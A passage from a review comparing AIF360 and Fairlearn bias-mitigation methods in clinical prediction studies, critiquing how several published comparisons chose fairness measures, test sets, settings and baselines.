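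Matos and colleagues accept this argument. They distinguish measures that treat existing patterns of care as a fair baseline from those that do not, and suggest that the second kind may be more appropriate when past outcomes reflect unequal access. For a program that offers extra care, a large difference in selection rates may be the first sign that the records leave out one group.

Equal selection rates are the right target only if the groups have equal needs, as they do in the sepsis example. A more careful version, conditional statistical parity, compares selection rates among patients who are similar in medically relevant ways, such as in their other illnesses. Matos and colleagues recommend it if the groups have no real differences in risk after that adjustment.

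Gaps can also matter when every group benefits. Matos and colleagues warn that a model's performance may decline after a hospital starts using it, and that the groups that gained least may be the first to lose out. If a model only just meets the minimum for one group, even a small decline could take that group below it.

Mitigation software cannot correct unequal access to care. Pfohl and colleagues advise developers to involve patients and community groups in working out how the records became biased and what the model's predictions will lead to. They add that the right decision may be not to use a model, so a toolkit comparison should include the care patients would get without one.

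## What comparisons on clinical data have found

Several teams have compared mitigation methods on health data, and some used both AIF360 and Fairlearn. They disagree about which method works best, and sometimes about whether mitigation helps. None isolated the effect of the software, so readers have to rule out differences in patients, methods and measures before attributing the disagreement to a toolkit.

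### AIF360 and Fairlearn on MIMIC-III

A Brazilian study by Silva and Berton, *Analyzing the Trade-off Between Fairness and Model Performance in Supervised Learning*, comes closest to a direct comparison. They used 24 laboratory results from MIMIC-III to predict heart failure, coronary artery disease and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each diagnosis, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between patients with and without the disease. They measured gaps by sex, marital status and ethnic group.

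They took CorrelationRemover and adversarial training from Fairlearn, and equalized odds post-processing from AIF360. Their fullest results are for heart failure, with sex as the protected attribute. The paper's "equalized odds" measure covers only the gap in false positive rates, so the table uses plainer names. All figures are in percentage points:

| | Boosted trees | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
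| Accuracy lost, CorrelationRemover (Fairlearn) | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy lost, equalized odds method (AIF360) | 3.9 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Cut in true positive rate gap, CorrelationRemover | 3.0 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| Cut in true positive rate gap, equalized odds method | 3.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Cut in false positive rate gap, CorrelationRemover | 2.0 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| Cut in false positive rate gap, equalized odds method | 6.6 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

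AIF360's method narrowed the gaps by at least as much as CorrelationRemover did in five of the six comparisons, but it reduced accuracy more with every model. For the other two diagnoses, the paper gives the true positive rate gap after post-processing and the false positive rate gap after CorrelationRemover, so readers cannot compare the two methods.

Adversarial training cut the neural network's gap in true positive rates by about 92% for heart failure but widened it by about 35% for coronary artery disease. The network's accuracy for heart failure fell from 85.7% to 74%.

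All these figures are uncertain because Silva and Berton may have altered the test data. To balance the diagnoses, they created synthetic patients by blending similar real ones, and removed patients whose nearest neighbors mostly had a different diagnosis. They write in one passage that they did this only to the training data, but in another that they split the data after balancing it. If they balanced first, the test set contains blends of training patients and lacks some of the hardest cases.

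They also describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. AIF360's method solves for equal rates in whatever data it receives, so if they fitted it on the test patients, it was almost certain to close the gaps in that group. That might explain why it cut the neural network's gap in true positive rates by more than 96% for all three diagnoses. They used a single split and one random seed, so we also can't tell how much the results would vary.

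Even with perfect test data, the study could not have ranked the toolkits. AIF360's method aims directly at equal error rates and CorrelationRemover does not, so the outcome is roughly what one would expect from their objectives. If the team had chosen Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer and AIF360's disparate impact remover, the results might well have been reversed. AIF360 also has its own adversarial method, so a direct comparison was possible.

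### Twelve methods on seven health datasets

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) ran a far larger comparison, testing 12 mitigation methods with six types of model on seven health datasets. The datasets range from 677 women tested for diabetes to 73,450 hospital records of patients with diabetes. Some have several protected attributes, so there are 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, and 792 experiments in total. They scored each experiment on 11 fairness measures and four performance measures.

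CorrelationRemover and ThresholdOptimizer came from Fairlearn, and the other ten methods came from AIF360. An average score for each package would therefore compare two different sets of methods. It would also count exponentiated gradient under AIF360, although that method runs Fairlearn's code.

The study is more informative about measures. Criscuolo and colleagues count a model as fair on a measure if the gap between groups is below 0.15, and they calculate every gap in two ways. One is the difference between the groups' rates. The other takes the ratio of the rates, v, and rescales it:

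gap = (v − 1) / (v + 1).

On this scale, a limit of 0.15 allows ratios from 0.74 to 1.35, a wider band than Aequitas's 0.8 to 1.25.

The two calculations can give opposite results on the same predictions. One of the 11 measures is the share of all patients in a group who have the outcome but are not flagged. In the audit example, this share is 3% in group A (120 of 4,000 patients) and 6% in group B (60 of 1,000). The difference of 0.03 passes easily, but the ratio of 2 gives a gap of 0.33, which fails.

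When this measure is calculated as a difference, a model cannot fail it for rare outcomes. About 4% of the patients in the study's sepsis dataset died, so even if a model missed every death among the women and none among the men, the difference would be only about 0.04.

Criscuolo and colleagues found that ratios were generally stricter than differences, and that the choice between them affected which method came first. They group the 11 combinations by how evenly the outcomes and protected groups are distributed. In the five combinations that are balanced in one respect, the best post-processing method differs between ratios and differences on seven of the 11 measures. They describe equalized odds post-processing as the best on 10 of the 11 measures, but this counts every measure on which it comes first under either calculation, and it comes first under both on only three.

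The results also depended on whether variation between test samples was counted. The team used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn. Before any mitigation, the logistic regression model for Alzheimer's disease passed all 11 measures by ratio for men and women when only the averages counted, but five when the standard deviation also had to stay within the limit.

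Passing many measures can also be a sign of a weak model, because random predictions would treat groups equally too. On the large diabetes dataset, every unmitigated model passed at least nine measures, and Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that strong performance and fairness can coexist. But the models' accuracy ranged from 54.0% to 61.6%, and always predicting the more common outcome would have been 57% accurate.

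### What the rankings in FAIR-CARE compare

The study's best-known trade-off concerns Alzheimer's disease. The base model was a set of extremely randomized trees, which combines many decision trees with partly random splits. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate in one score:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 0.837 | 0.740 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.714 | 0.539 |
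| Prejudice remover | 0.828 | 0.749 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.827 | 0.722 |

Optimized pre-processing, an AIF360 method that randomly edits patients' features and outcomes within set limits, improved most of the fairness measures but appears to have lowered accuracy by 12 points. The Alzheimer's dataset has 33 columns, but the method accepts only two-valued features and did not handle larger datasets well, so the team gave it only the five features most closely related to the outcome. Discarding the other features may explain some of the lost accuracy, and running the base model on the same five would have shown how much.

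Prejudice remover's result has a different problem, because it also reflects the switch from trees to logistic regression.

Optimized pre-processing did more worrying damage on heart attack data. The model met nine of the 11 fairness measures, up from between four and six, and its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%. But its true positive rate fell from 96% to 36%, which means it went from missing about one death in 25 to missing nearly two in three. Criscuolo and colleagues report this drop but still recommend the method as the pre-processing choice for similar datasets. The accuracy before pre-processing is also high enough to suggest that some predictors leaked the outcome.

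Learned fair representations also needed special treatment. It performed so badly at first that the team ran it on balanced samples of about 1,000 patients, kept only the most relevant features and tuned it by hand. It then ranked first for accuracy among the pre-processing methods. The team ran most other methods with default settings on the full data.

The post-processing rankings, by number of fairness measures met, were:

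| Data | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Skewed in every respect (five combinations) | Equalized odds, then reject option and ThresholdOptimizer, then calibrated equalized odds |
| Balanced in one respect (five) | Equalized odds, then calibrated equalized odds, then reject option and ThresholdOptimizer |
| Balanced in two respects (one) | ThresholdOptimizer, then the other three |

Most of the differences behind these rankings were not statistically significant. Reject option classification performed significantly better than the other three post-processing methods only on the large diabetes dataset, where it had higher recall and F1. However, it failed to converge on the full dataset, so the team ran it on at most 5,000 patients and five features, which means it was not tested on the same set of patients as the other methods.

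Two methods in the table, AIF360's equalized odds method and Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, come from the same 2016 paper, so this is the clinical study that comes closest to running one method in two packages. If the group rankings hold for each dataset, AIF360's version met more fairness measures on ten of the 11 combinations. Fairlearn's version kept significantly more accuracy on the data balanced in one respect.

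The settings are a more likely cause of this than a difference in implementation. Criscuolo and colleagues used default settings wherever possible. The two packages' defaults differ in input and objective, and Fairlearn's default constraint is demographic parity. The paper describes the constraint only as chosen by the user. If the team kept the default, the two functions optimized for different kinds of fairness.

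AIF360's method also often failed with a division-by-zero error when a group was small. After cleaning, the sepsis dataset had 878 patients and about 35 deaths, about 14 of them among women. Five-fold cross-validation would leave roughly three of the women's deaths in each test set. The team reduced the number of folds until the error went away, so this method did not always have the same training and test sets as the others.

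### Different winners for different diseases

Other work suggests that a ranking from one disease may not carry over to the next. Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, compared methods on three tasks, and each had a different winner:

| Task | Best method | Reported improvement in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Adversarial debiasing | 95% |
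| Stroke prediction | Reweighing | 41% |
| Alzheimer's detection | Reject option classification | Nearly 50% |

The percentages do not show which method helped patients most, because they are relative to the size of the original gap. For example, removing 95% of a gap of 0.02 narrows it by 0.019, while removing 41% of a gap of 0.30 narrows it by 0.123. Dehghani and colleagues also chose fairness measures to suit each task, so the three improvements may not be on the same scale.

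The result for Alzheimer's disease conflicts with FAIR-CARE, in which equalized odds was the best post-processing method on similar data and reject option classification ranked lower. Both teams used several measures and protected attributes, and changing either could reverse the ranking. The conflict therefore provides weak evidence about the methods and none about the packages.

Paiva, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *FairHealthGrid*, using a different scoring system. They searched combinations of models and mitigation methods on three healthcare datasets and gave each combination a composite fairness score, with weights that reflect how much risk the user will tolerate. They then sorted the combinations into five regions, from "Win-Win" to "Lose-Lose". Results varied widely between datasets, and no combination was best on all three. Some researchers worked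 on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

Composite scores add another source of disagreement, because two hospitals with the same predictions could weight the score's components differently and rank the methods differently, even though both used the tool correctly.

### Synthetic patients and real ones

The sharpest contrast between datasets comes from tests of a single toolkit. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) present a package that applies methods alone and in combination, and measures gaps across groups defined by both race and gender. They tested it first on synthetic patients and then on 11,160 people in the All of Us program with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke.

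The clinical task was to use 385 features to predict whether a person would have a stroke within two years. The development set had 8,777 people from six states. The test set had 2,383 people from five other states, and its records were from a later period. The test is demanding because Black participants made up 9% of the development set but 28% of the test set, and the share of people who had a stroke rose from 7% to 15%.

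The table shows the average change after mitigation. A negative change in the first two rows means a smaller gap:

| | Synthetic, one method | Synthetic, combined | Stroke, one method | Stroke, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | −0.018 | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Demographic parity gap | −0.015 | −0.029 | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| AUROC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.004 | −0.021 | −0.015 | −0.026 |

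On the synthetic data, single methods narrowed the gaps on average, and combinations narrowed them further. On the real patient data, both widened the gaps on average. Only 22.3% of the single-method runs and 26.2% of the combined runs reduced the equalized odds gap.

The synthetic result is less impressive than it looks because Souligne and colleagues built most of the datasets around one kind of bias each, chosen to match what a particular method corrects. For example, one dataset had wrong outcome labels near the decision boundary, to suit a method that changes labels there. Such tests are good for checking that code works, but a hospital rarely knows which biases its records contain, and there may be several.

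Some combinations helped. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, started with an equalized odds gap of 0.063. Reweighing the patients and then training on samples balanced by group reduced the gap to 0.014, while AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. But this was among the best of many combinations, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

Two of the paper's highlighted results do not match its own baselines. The paper reports that reweighing and training a separate model for each group changed the SVM's equalized odds gap by −0.362, to 0.138. That implies a starting gap of 0.500, but the baseline table gives 0.174. If the table is right, the gap shrank by only 0.036, about a tenth of the stated amount. The SVM's change in demographic parity does not match its baseline either.

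The paper reports that one pre-processing method raised the AUROC of logistic regression by 0.238, to 0.748. But the stated baseline is 0.773, so the method apparently lowered AUROC by 0.025. Both highlighted results are best treated as unconfirmed until the team corrects them.

The decision tree's baseline equalized odds gap is 1.000, which on the usual definition means that one group had a true or false positive rate of 0% and another had 100%. The test set includes 679 Black participants, so at the overall stroke rate, roughly 50 Black men and 50 Black women should have had strokes. It seems unlikely that a model would catch all the strokes in one group of that size and none in another. The groups used in the calculation may have been much smaller, in which case a few patients could account for many of the reported changes.

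FairSelect has its own versions of several methods that AIF360 also offers, and methods with the same name may differ. For example, FairSelect's reject option method adjusts the cut-offs according to each group's performance instead of changing labels within a band. Reweighing would be easier to check, since both packages base the weights on the joint distribution of group and outcome, but Souligne and colleagues did not run the AIF360 version alongside theirs.

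### Three stages and ten groups

Most mitigation methods handle one protected attribute at a time. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) argues that this neglects how correcting for one attribute affects the others, and proposes training a model for accuracy first and then fine-tuning it for fairness on several attributes. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues instead merged race, gender and age into a single attribute with ten groups.

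The data came from a healthcare organization in Ireland and covered 376,357 members. The model predicted which members would become "detractors", people who give negative feedback about their insurance coverage, rather than a clinical outcome. Every group had at least 9,217 members, so small samples are less of a concern than in the other studies. White men aged 65 and over were the reference group.

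Kennedy and colleagues tested disparate impact remover, exponentiated gradient and equalized odds post-processing, alone and in every combination, and calculated all the fairness measures with AIF360. The table gives the ratio of selection rates for Asian men aged 65 and over, the worst-affected group. It also gives the average distance of that ratio from 1 across all nine comparison groups, calculated from the published results:

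| Methods | Ratio for older Asian men | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Equalized odds | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Disparate impact remover and equalized odds | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Exponentiated gradient and equalized odds | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Disparate impact remover and exponentiated gradient | 0.79 | 0.11 |
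| All three | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The team concludes that interventions at several stages work better than one, but on this measure exponentiated gradient seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding equalized odds barely changed its result, and adding disparate impact remover made it worse. Dehghani and colleagues likewise found that combining stages did not consistently help.

Equalized odds post-processing did surprisingly little by itself. The average odds difference for older Asian men was −0.53 afterwards, almost the same as before. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that post-processing needs earlier corrections to build on. Their pooling of everyone outside the reference group as unprivileged may also be a cause. AIF360's version of the method handles only two groups. If they used that version, it would have matched the combined error rates of the other nine groups to those of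 older white men, and left the differences among the nine in place.

The claim that improving fairness barely reduced performance is also uncertain. The base model's F1 was about 0.27, and exponentiated gradient kept 93% of it on average. But the fairness and performance figures do not seem to describe the same predictions. For older Asian men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.33 and difference of −0.57 imply rates of about 28% for them and 85% for the reference group. Older white women have a measured selection rate almost equal to the reference group's, yet the accuracy, recall and F1 figures imply that the model flagged only about a quarter of them, roughly the same share as for older Asian men.

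The most likely explanation is that the performance figures use a separate cut-off for each group, which the team tuned to maximize F1, while the fairness figures use the same cut-off for all groups. If so, the retained F1 was not calculated from the predictions that achieved parity. Tuning the cut-offs by group may also have removed much of the disparity before any of the three methods ran.

The team scored the post-processed models on 10% of the data and the other models on a different 40%, which they acknowledge limits direct comparison.

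### The controls each study met

The table sets four of the studies against the main controls for a toolkit comparison:

| Control | Silva and Berton | Criscuolo and colleagues | Souligne and colleagues | Kennedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients for every method | Yes | No, some methods ran on smaller samples | Yes | No, post-processed models had a separate test set |
| Same type of base model | Yes, except for adversarial training | Yes, except for some in-processing methods | Yes, except where a method trains its own | Yes |
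| Same method in two toolkits | No | Nearly, but with unmatched settings | No | No |
| One set of measures for all methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning | Simple fixed settings | Defaults, with one method tuned by hand | Tuned on patients from two states | Cut-offs tuned for each group |
| Repeated runs | One split, one seed | One round of cross-validation | One split, by state and date | One split |

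On repeated runs, the opioid study did better than any of these, with 10.

### Where the disagreements come from

The effect of the measure is the easiest to establish, because a team can apply two measures to the same predictions. In FAIR-CARE, switching from ratios to differences changed which post-processing method won on most measures for one group of datasets, even though the patients and software stayed the same. If two studies report opposite rankings, it therefore makes sense to check their formulas first.

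Kennedy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the methods differ. They ran disparate impact remover and exponentiated gradient on the same members, with the same model type and test set. The selection ratio for older Asian men was 0.40 with disparate impact remover and 0.99 with exponentiated gradient. A gap that large in a group of thousands is unlikely to be chance. It also makes sense, because exponentiated gradient constrains the model's predictions, while disparate impact remover changes only its inputs. The gap between AIF360 and Fairlearn on MIMIC-III probably has a similar cause, though the evidence is weaker.

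FairSelect isolates the effect of the data better than the other studies because the same code narrowed gaps in synthetic patients and widened them in real ones. The results Dehghani and colleagues got when they changed the disease also suggest that the data affect the outcome. Chance may explain part of both results, particularly in small groups.

Software affects what researchers can run. To use AIF360's methods, the FAIR-CARE team had to drop features, shrink samples and change the number of folds. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* used Fairlearn 0.10.0 for conventional models but custom code for deep-learning models, which Fairlearn supported only in part. The paper describes the custom versions as equivalent, but its correlation removal drops features that are closely related to the protected attribute, whereas Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover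 keeps the features and transforms them. Any difference in fairness between the deep-learning and conventional models could therefore come from the model, the method or the code.

None of these studies measures an implementation difference, and incomplete documentation makes such differences harder to measure. *BiMi Sheets* checked the online documentation of AIF360 and Fairlearn for selected characteristics of their methods and found that these were often left implicit, so users had to work them out from prior knowledge. It calls this a "documentation debt". A team that wanted to match AIF360's equalized odds method with Fairlearn's would have to read the source code of both.
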